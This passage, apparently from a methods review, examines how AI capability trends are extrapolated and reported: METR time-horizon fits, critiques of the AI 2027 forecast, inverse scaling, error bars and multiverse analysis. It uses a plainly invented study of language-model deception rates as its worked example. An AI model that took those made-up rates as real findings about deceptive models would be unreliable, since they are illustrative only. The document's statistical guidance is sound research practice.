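| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

Each interval is calculated as if its curve had the right shape, so none of them covers the risk of having picked the wrong one. The leave-one-out scores can't remove that risk, because they measure only how well a curve fills gaps in past data, and all four curves do that well.

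METR pointed out that its data go back to 2019 and guessed that the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted the curves to all the models, the curves' scores moved closer together. Including the older models also introduced a kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimated date from Moss's initial assumption.

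Some algebra shows why this happens. Suppose a team has two years of data in which horizons doubled every four months. A straight line through the logarithms gives D = 3t doublings after t years. Two other analysts bend the line slightly:

D = 3t + c·t(t − 2), with c = 0.25 or c = −0.25

All three curves agree at the start and end of the data. Halfway through, the two bent curves differ from the straight line by a quarter of a doubling, or less than 20%. Four years after the last measurement, the bent curves predict 24 and 12 doublings and the straight line predicts 18, so the highest forecast is about 4,000 times the lowest.

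For any bend of this kind, extending the curve by k times the span of the data makes the gap, in doublings, 4k(k + 1) times the largest gap inside the data.

| Extension beyond the data | Growth of the gap, in doublings | Gap between forecasts, if the curves differ by up to 20% inside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Half the span | 3 times | a factor of 1.7 |
| The whole span | 8 times | a factor of 4.3 |
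| Twice the span | 24 times | a factor of about 80 |

Estimates of a single model's horizon are uncertain by much more than 20%, so a bend that greatly affects the forecast can easily go unnoticed in the fit.

### A hyperbola and an S-curve

Researchers can also easily misjudge how well a curve fits past data. A 2025 blog post claimed that a hyperbola fits METR's time horizons better than an exponential does. The hyperbola was h = A/(t₁ − t)^q, which becomes infinite at the date t₁, so the post suggested that something like a singularity might be near. A reader reran the shared data and code and found a mistake in the comparison. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It then compared the two curves by squared error in the horizons, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimize.

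The reader then fitted both curves in both ways:

| Curve | Total squared error, fitted to horizons | Total squared error, fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola (q = 2) | 0.209 | about 6.9 |

The exponential did better in both columns, and the original post's author accepted the correction. The reader did not conclude that growth would stay exponential. A double exponential fitted about as well and predicted much faster growth, while an S-curve had a lower error and predicted much slower growth.

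Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made a case for the S-curve. METR had considered one and reported that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues took 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the usual S-shaped function. They chose the three constants that minimised the mean squared error in h. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

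This comparison has the same flaw as the one in the blog post, because METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. Squared error in minutes also gives early models almost no influence on the fit. A 10% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes counts 25,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a horizon of one minute, so a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determined nearly the whole shape of the curve.

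Later models have far exceeded the curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the best models of mid-2025 were below two hours, so the ceiling must be below about four. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, exceeded that at nearly five hours, as did even the lower bound of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

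Ge and colleagues also had a more elaborate model, which treats a system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1. On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve rises in a nearly straight line until its inflection point and then flattens. Multiplying S-curves adds their slopes on that axis. Growth therefore looks roughly exponential while new technologies keep arriving, slows as each one matures, and stops after the last. Their fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

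Horizons have since grown faster than either forecast. The idea behind the model could still be right if a third technology has arrived, but a model that can add a technology whenever growth continues predicts little unless someone specifies when the next one will arrive. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although in its abstract they still say that they do not aim to give a rigorous forecast. The evidence supported their claim that exponential forecasts are fragile, but not the claim in the title.

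### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, the most widely read forecast to use METR's data, bent the trend upwards. Published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, it is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. An accompanying statistical model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended the trend in METR's 80% horizons, with 45% of its weight on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

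If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, then n doublings take

T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months. When d is below 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − d), however large n becomes. With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table starts from 15 minutes, the model's starting value, and leaves out the further speed-up that the model expected from AI helping with research.

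| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After one year, the two forecasts are too close for METR's measurements to distinguish. After three years, one forecast is less than two working weeks and the other is about five working years.

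A physicist who writes as titotal objected in a June 2025 critique that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would give the same date. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable. That is consistent, but it means the forecast depends almost entirely on T and d, and d came from judgement. One forecaster's estimates of how much easier doublings become implied a d of about 0.93 when comparing hours with weeks, and about 0.7 when comparing weeks with years. With T = 4.5, those values put the infinite horizon 64 months and 15 months away.

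The forecasters' main argument for a superexponential rests on METR's definition of a horizon rather than on the data. An AI that could do everything human experts do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon by that definition. If such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. The forecasters also argue that a one-year project needs much the same planning and error-correction as a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. These are reasonable arguments that the trend will eventually bend upward, but they give little indication of when. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before an AI with an infinite horizon arrives.

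titotal also ran the model backwards. It was supposed to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research, with 1 meaning no help. For past years it gave values below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down. The cause was a bug. Halfway between a present speed-up of 1.1 and a future one of 8.5, the code took the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The forecasters had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median from the version based on time horizons moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

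A separate dispute concerns the published graph, which showed METR's measurements with a steep curve running through them into 2027. The forecasters had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling of the horizon was supposed to be 15% easier, but readers could easily assume that it came from the model. Long after titotal's critique, the forecasters also found a bug in the plotting code, which had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier. The resulting curve was at the edge of what the model produced and grew faster in 2025 than the model's central path.

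Two of the people behind *AI 2027* had meanwhile cited new models landing near the curve as early support for the forecast. The forecasters replied that the mistake had made their evidence look weaker, since the correct curve was lower and the new models' horizons would have looked even better beside it. They are right about the direction of the effect. But as they also say, the new points were mostly evidence that doublings had become faster, not that each doubling was faster than the last, which is the claim that made the curve unusual.

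The two sides agreed on the broader point. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the past. Superhuman coders arrive in less than a year on one curve and never on another. The forecasters said they liked that part of the critique, but they disagreed with titotal about what to do next. titotal advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, while the forecasters thought a flawed model still improves on intuition alone.

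### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project has since graded its own predictions, starting with *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

| When graded | Compared with | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 80% horizon on the model's central path | 1.04 |
| Early 2026 | 80% horizon on the published curve | 0.66 |
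| Early 2026 | All numerical predictions | about 0.65 |
| August 2026 | All numerical predictions still open | 0.70 to 0.90 |

So the same horizons were on schedule by the model and a third too slow by the graph that most people saw.

Progress may fall behind the forecast's central path, which put the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November the longest 50% horizon among public models was 27 hours, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, public models would take almost eight more months to reach 120 hours even at 50% success. This comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed since the forecast.

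Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a much larger shortfall. At 80% success, the horizon projected in *AI 2027* was 111 times as long as the one OpenAI had found in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. But horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark results were already 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so the projection was only about 3 times as long as the benchmark estimates. Most of Naam's gap therefore comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and work inside a company, and a differently shaped curve would not remove that difference.

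The forecasters' expected dates have moved in both directions. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an AI that a company would keep rather than all its human programmers. By April 2026 his median was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because of METR's new task suite and newly tested models. In August, the group explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) why it now gave horizons less weight. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree so much about the superexponential that their forecasts end up far apart. The group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is easier to say how large a speed-up would amount to replacing them.

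In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From this they inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They extended several trends, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 speed-up, their full model gave a median date of February 2027.

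Showing several extrapolations is good practice, but the earliest date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few simulations consistent with a result to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and those simulations have the most extreme settings. METR's own range for the overall speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3. If research is fully automated in 2027, the original date will have been right, but that won't show that the original curve was sound, because the group returned to 2027 on different evidence.

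### Has the trend already bent?

Forecasters also have to choose where the trend begins. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies a horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 64.

In 2025, Epoch AI tested its capabilities index for a break of this kind. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break date, and the best-fitting date was in April 2024. After that, the index rose by about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before. This supports the idea that progress sped up, though, as mentioned earlier, harder tests entered the index at about the same time.

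A search for the best break date will nearly always find one that improves the fit, even in data from a single straight line, so an ordinary significance test gives too many false positives. A team can correct for this by generating many artificial datasets from one line with the same scatter, running the same search on each, and counting how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data. Even a real break shows only that the rate changed once, not whether the new rate will last, keep rising, or fall back to the old one.

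Forecasters who chose a rate between the two have tended to underestimate progress. In December 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters' median estimate of the doubling time was 5.5 to 6 months, but the latest measurement is 3.6 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his March 2025 projections of the trend to the end of 2026 and found them too slow.

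Cotra allowed more for a possible break in the trend. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster rate continued. Within about a month, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 made that forecast look far too low. In November, however, the longest horizon was 27 hours, not far above the forecast. The interval around the 12-hour estimate was so wide that the estimate was never strong evidence against a year-end forecast.

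### When larger models do worse

Trends in behaviour can reverse. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and its organisers chose 11 winners. In one, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π equal to 462, and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to stick with the usual value and answer 3. A plot of these results seems worrying for safety because it suggests that the problem will get worse with every new generation.

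*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and up to five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. As models grew, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning improved the trends further.

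They suggested that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task that medium-sized models can learn but only larger models can ignore. In a hypothetical test with two options per question, small models that have learned neither task would guess, medium-sized models that have learned only the misleading task would always answer wrongly, and large models that have learned the real task would always answer correctly. Plotted against model size, accuracy would form a U-shape.

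| Model size | Chance of having learned the misleading task | Chance of having learned the real task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 40% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Here the two chances are independent, and both rise steadily with size. Accuracy falls at first and then rises, so someone who had tested only the first three sizes would have forecast a further fall. A team would have to measure the two skills separately to predict the rise.

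Four of the tasks showed no recovery from inverse scaling within the range tested, and researchers have found new cases since. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) asked language models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly reverse. In one experiment, the models saw the early part of simulated epidemics in which daily infections rose exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models gave worse long-range forecasts, as judged by a score that compares the whole range of predicted outcomes with what happened. They were better at spotting the exponential and extended it more aggressively, which raised their highest predictions but hardly moved their lowest ones. When growth was linear and ended in the same kind of sudden drop, more capable models did better, as usual. The experiment therefore links the problem to extrapolating accelerating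 growth rather than to sudden drops in general. It is not yet known whether even more capable models will learn to expect the reversal.

A safety team that finds a worsening trend should report it as a fact about the model sizes it tested. The same applies to improving trends, because a fault that shrinks between 1 and 70 billion parameters could return in a larger model that has learned a new way to exhibit it.

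### Benchmarks that do not follow a line

Developers would like to predict a large model's benchmark scores from small models, as they already do with pretraining loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often this is possible, using 46 tasks for which earlier researchers had published results at several scales. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to follow.

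The plots were sorted by eye, so another reader might group some tasks differently. Even if every label were right, 46 tasks is a small sample. If they were a random selection of benchmarks, the 95% interval for the share that scale smoothly would be about 25% to 53%. Some irregular tasks might also become predictable with a continuous score or more test questions. The result is still a good reason not to assume a smooth curve for an untested behaviour. It also suggests a selection effect, because a researcher who tries many benchmarks and publishes scaling plots only for the tidy ones will make performance look more predictable than it is.

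### Testing a forecast before and after

The best way to test an extrapolation before new data exists is to fit the curve without the largest or latest models and see how well it predicts them. Leaving out models at random is a much weaker test, because most of them will fall between models used in the fit.

The invented deception study used too few prompts for such a test to distinguish between two curves. A power law fitted to its three smaller models predicts a deception rate of 11.7% for the 64-billion-parameter model, and a straight line against the logarithm of size predicts 8.3%. The measured rate was 11%, closer to the power law's prediction, but with 200 prompts the 95% interval is 6.7% to 15.3%, which includes both predictions. With 3,000 prompts and the same rate, the interval would be 9.9% to 12.1%. That would count against the straight line if the team had measured the smaller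 models as precisely.

A held-out model can test a curve only once. If the team changes the equation after seeing the result, that model has become part of the data used to choose the curve. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their best-of-n equation before seeing the data they tested it on.

When several forms pass, the figure should show all of them, each with its own interval. Averaging them into one line would hide their disagreement, and the average of an S-curve and a hyperbola matches neither forecast. If a decision needs a single probability, the team can weight the forms, but it should say whether the weights came from the data or from judgement. Running each curve backwards is a quick extra check, and it exposed the bug in the *AI 2027* model.

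The caption should also state how far the team is willing to extend the curve, in the units of the horizontal axis. By the earlier arithmetic, a small disagreement inside the data stays modest when the curve is extended by half the data's span, but becomes very large at twice the span. For models from 1 to 64 billion parameters, an extension of half the span on a logarithmic axis ends at 512 billion. A claim about a 10-trillion-parameter model would need more support than the curve, such as an understanding of what causes the behaviour.

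A forecast that someone can score later needs a number, a date, a probability, a named source for the outcome and a scoring rule fixed in advance. When AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the category averages because they stop one topic from dominating the result. That reason is sensible, but the group gave it after the outcomes were known, and a reader could defend either method.

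## Reporting and rechecking a figure

Readers could spot most of the problems described so far if a figure came with a few more facts and an extra panel. Existing standards require some of these facts, mainly those about curve fitting and error bars. They contain almost nothing on axes or tradeoff curves, and they don't require extra panels.

### Checklists that already exist

Li and colleagues wrote a four-part checklist for scaling laws to accompany their survey:

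- **Hypothesis:** the equation, its variables and constants, and the reasoning behind it.
- **Training:** how many models the team trained, their sizes, how it counted parameters and compute, and how it chose settings such as the learning rate.
- **Data collection:** which checkpoints it evaluated, on what metric, and whether it altered the raw scores, for example by interpolating between them.
- **Fitting:** the loss function, the algorithm and its starting points, any points the team dropped, and how it checked the law.

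Full answers do not guarantee a correct fit. The Chinchilla paper reports its fitting algorithm, loss function and starting points, making its entry for fitting one of the most complete in the survey, but the fit was still wrong because of the coding error described earlier. That error was in the fitting code, and the checklist has questions only about training code.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a more general checklist in 2019, along with a policy on submitting code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*). The current guidelines on error bars appear in the appendix of *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). Under these guidelines, authors should say what the bars capture (such as variation across random starting points), how they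 computed them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. One copy of the form, *paper information checklist*, lists the computation needed for error bars as an example of a good reason. That is understandable, but it lets authors omit error bars for the large training runs where chance variation is hardest to judge.

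### Error bars for evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If sᵢ is the score on question i and the n questions are independent, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. If a model fails 8 of 100 trials, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points and the usual 95% interval is 2.7% to 13.3%.

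Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that fails one question in a group is more likely to fail the others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n)·√(Σ_groups (Σ_questions (sᵢ − s̄))²)

Suppose the 100 trials consist of 20 scenarios with five wordings each, and the failures come from two scenarios, five from one and three from the other. The standard error clustered by scenario is then 5.5 points, twice the ordinary one. The difference can be larger in practice. When Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44.

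When two models answer the same questions, the standard error behind the paired interval described earlier equals

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. In the earlier example of models that got 120 and 130 of 200 questions right, r is 0.86, which is why the paired interval was so much narrower. Miller recommends publishing r, since readers who have it can calculate the narrower interval without seeing the answers.

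The number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ is

n = (z₁ + z₂)²·(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the constants used earlier for seeds, ω² is the variance across questions in the true gap between the models, σ² is the average variance of one model's repeated answers to a question, and K is the number of answers per question. With Miller's illustrative values (ω² = 1/9 and no variation between repeated answers), a team would need 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With 200 questions, the difference would have to be at least 6.6 points for the same chance of detection.

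These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well this works on small tests. They simulated models with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

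They recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After 8 failures and 92 successes, the probabilities follow a Beta(9, 93) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

| Method | 8 failures in 100 | 0 failures in 100 |
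|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 2.7% to 13.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 4.1% to 15.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Bayesian | 4.2% to 15.0% | 0.02% to 3.6% |

The usual formula does worst near zero, where many safety results lie. In a test of 100 trials, a model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance of passing every trial, and the usual interval then has zero width. Over many such tests, the usual interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval.

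The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the method still generally did no worse than the usual one. Miller's formulas were meant for tests with many questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. For a simple pass rate, the Wilson interval is the safer default, since it takes one line of code and works with any number of questions. Miller's clustered standard error is also unreliable when there are few groups of questions, and in the simulations only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct intervals.

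### A reporting standard, step by step

The standard below follows the order in which researchers make a figure. Items marked "new" and all the extra panels are proposals that go beyond the four standards just described. Many of them come from the studies discussed under each step.

| Step | What to disclose | What to plot beside the figure | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Metric, data set and number of questions; any cutoff (new) | A continuous score, or both parts of a ratio | Jumps and trends created by the formula |
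| Axes | Reason for the scale and range (new) | The same points on the other scale, if the claim is about shape | Misjudged growth |
| Runs | Number of models, points dropped, what the error bars cover; failed runs (new) | Every run as a dot, with a separate line for each model family | Lucky seeds and trends from one developer |
| Smoothing | Any change to the raw scores; window and checkpoint spacing (new) | The raw line | Shifted jumps and false waves |
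| Joining | Whether a user could achieve the scores on the line, and how the team chose the frontier (new) | A second measurement of the chosen points | Impossible tradeoffs and lucky frontiers |
| Fitting | Equation, loss function, algorithm and starting points; fitting code (new) | Residuals, and the best rival equation | Wrong shapes and failed searches |
| Extending | Any test of the fit by extrapolation; the furthest point the team would defend (new) | Every equation that passed, each with its interval | Forecasts that depend on one equation |

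Few figures need every panel. A bar chart of three models has no smoothing or fitting to report, and a plot used only to show that a rate rose doesn't need a second equation fitted for comparison. The most important panel tests the claim in the paper's abstract.

For the invented deception study, the whole disclosure would fit in a caption. The caption would state that each point is one trained model from a single family, tested once on 200 prompts, and that the error bars are Wilson intervals, which do not include variation from retraining. It would also state that the team chose the power law after seeing the data, and that a straight line against the logarithm of model size fits about as well but predicts half as high a rate as the power law at 1,024 billion parameters. The team would add that it would not defend either curve beyond 512 billion parameters.

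### Running every defensible analysis

A caption can mention one or two alternatives. A team can run every combination of choices to find out how much they matter together. Steegen and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) quotes their definition, in which the analysis is performed over "the whole set of data sets that arise from different reasonable choices". In 2020 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a closely related method, specification-curve analysis. As *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes it, researchers define the reasonable analyses, plot their estimates in order of size, and show the choices behind each one.

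Suppose the team in the deception study could reasonably define deception in two ways. The broad definition covers any misleading reply and gives the original rates of 2%, 5%, 6% and 11% for models of 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. The strict definition covers only replies that contain a false statement and gives 1%, 4%, 3.5% and 3.5%. The team could also reasonably keep all four models or leave out the smallest, which often misunderstood the prompts, and could fit either a power law or a straight line against the logarithm of size. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses, all fitted here by least squares (on logarithms for the power law).

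| Definition | Models | Equation | Slope | Predicted rate at 1,024 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | All four | Power law | 0.38 | 32% |
| Broad | All four | Straight line | 1.4 points per doubling | 16% |
| Broad | Largest three | Power law | 0.28 | 23% |
| Broad | Largest three | Straight line | 1.5 points per doubling | 16% |
| Strict | All four | Power law | 0.26 | 9% |
| Strict | All four | Straight line | 0.35 points per doubling | 5% |
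| Strict | Largest three | Power law | −0.05 | 3% |
| Strict | Largest three | Straight line | −0.13 points per doubling | 3% |

Six of the eight slopes are positive. But a standard test for a trend in proportions, which compares the counts without fitting either equation, shows a significant rise only under the broad definition (p = 0.0002 with four models and 0.02 with three). Under the strict definition, p is 0.19 with four models and 0.79 with three. The data therefore support the claim that misleading replies become more common as models get larger, but not the claim that false statements do. Switching equations never changes the direction of the trend, though it can halve the forecast.

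The proportion of positive slopes is less informative than this breakdown because the proportion depends on which alternatives the team lists. If the team added a third definition that gave almost the same results as the broad one, 10 of 12 slopes would be positive, even though the team had no new evidence. The eight slopes also come from the same 800 answers, so they are not eight independent confirmations. *IPMAN* reports that scholars mostly want a multiverse to show how results depend on the choices, and argues that current plots do this poorly.

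A multiverse analysis is now cheap if it only reanalyses existing data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents list alternative analyses for ten papers from a management journal, screen out invalid ones before seeing any estimates, and run the rest. This took hours and cost tens of dollars per paper. The agents reproduced all the original results, and most of the 1,755 estimates had the same sign as the published result. But in eight of the ten papers, fewer than half of the valid analyses gave a significant result in the published direction. The choices that mattered most were largely missing from the published texts.

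Those percentages depend on what the agents judged to be valid. For three papers, the agents rated the authors' main choice as invalid. In a pilot study with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao also found that agents tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so people should add to any list of methods an agent draws up.

In machine learning, some alternatives require new training runs, which take more compute. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) reran a comparison of optimizers over many settings. The conclusion about which optimizer was better depended heavily on the learning rate.

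### Checking a published figure

A reader can test a figure without the authors' help, at least up to the last of these steps:

1. Count the independent points. Checkpoints from one training run do not count separately, and for a claim about language models in general, neither do several sizes from one family. Then subtract the number of constants in the fitted equation. If little or nothing is left, the plot can't reveal a wrong shape.
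2. Find out what the error bars cover. If the paper doesn't say, calculate √(p(1 − p)/n) for one point. For a rate of 6% on 200 prompts, this is 1.7 points. Bars that extend 1.7 points each way are probably standard errors, and bars that extend 3.3 points are probably 95% intervals. In either case, they almost certainly leave out variation between seeds.
3. Drop each end point in turn and refit. In the deception study with the broad definition, the exponent falls from 0.38 to 0.28 without the smallest model and rises to 0.40 without the largest. The direction of the trend survives, but a precise exponent would not.
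4. Replot the raw data, without smoothing or joining lines, on both linear and logarithmic axes. If the paper has no table of results, a vector graphic may contain the exact positions of the points, as it did for Chinchilla.
5. Ask the authors for the individual runs, including those that failed or that they left out, and for the score on each question. These allow paired and clustered errors, which nobody can recover from averages alone.

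Critics can also choose the analysis that best supports their conclusion. Someone who tries all eight analyses of the deception data and publishes only the negative slope found under the strict definition overstates the case against the original claim. To avoid this, a critic should write down the alternative analyses before running them and report all the results, including those that support the original claim.

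### Costs and objections

The most serious objection to the standard is that extra seeds take more compute, but a team can learn much about chance variation from its smaller models. Suppose each model in the deception study was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so that compute grows with the square of size. The four models then take 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 units of compute. Training all four models four more times would add 400% to the total, while doing so for only the three smaller ones would add 25%. The team would still have to assume that the largest model varies about as much as the others, and should say so. This may not hold if a skill appears in only some runs at the largest size.

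Another objection is that figures with all this information would be unreadable. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) suggest that a plot starts to look too busy with more than three or four lines. The appendix of *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) uses six figures to show a multiverse of 960 combinations. Howard and colleagues advise splitting crowded comparisons across several plots, or showing one representative comparison and describing the others in words. For the deception study, the main figure could show just the two definitions of deception, because the choice between them changes the conclusion, and the full table could go in an appendix.

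Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the growth of statistical requirements at NeurIPS. The 2021 checklist had one line on statistics, about whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. Recht considers this question reasonable, since some methods give stable results and others vary wildly, but calls the additions that began in 2023 "statistics creep". Machine learning has progressed quickly without much formal statistics. The argument is most persuasive when other researchers can easily rerun a result, so that weak claims soon fail. It is less persuasive for alignment, where a plot may describe a model that outsiders cannot test or a risk that nobody wants to confirm by letting it happen.

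Exploratory work is a harder case. A researcher who notices something odd in two models should be able to show it without first training ten more. NeurIPS allows for some early ideas through its "Concept & Feasibility" submission type, which its *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) describe as for highly original ideas too large to validate in a single paper. The reporting requirements should depend on the claim. A plot offered as a lead for others to follow needs only its raw points, the number of runs and an "exploratory" label. If the same plot supports a scaling law or a forecast in the abstract, it needs the rest of the standard.

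### Do checklists and preregistration change practice?

The evidence that checklists help is modest. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklist responses of 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors seemed to report summary statistics, such as means and error bars, and details of how they had tuned their models more often than before the checklist, but reporting may then have levelled off.

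This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier figures came from people who had checked the papers, while the later ones came from the authors' own answers. Magnusson and colleagues cite NeurIPS 2019, where authors said that code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, except that papers with "yes" for every item fell below the trend. They suspect that some of those papers' authors ticked every box without reading the questions.

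Later evidence suggests that many authors still put little effort into the forms. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 responses from papers at a 2025 conference. They classified 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers as poor or in bad faith, mostly because the explanations were very short or empty. This figure may overstate the problem, since a short explanation can be a good one. Their finding that 6% of the checklists contained contradictions is harder to dispute. For example, some authors answered "no" to a general question but "yes" to one of its parts.

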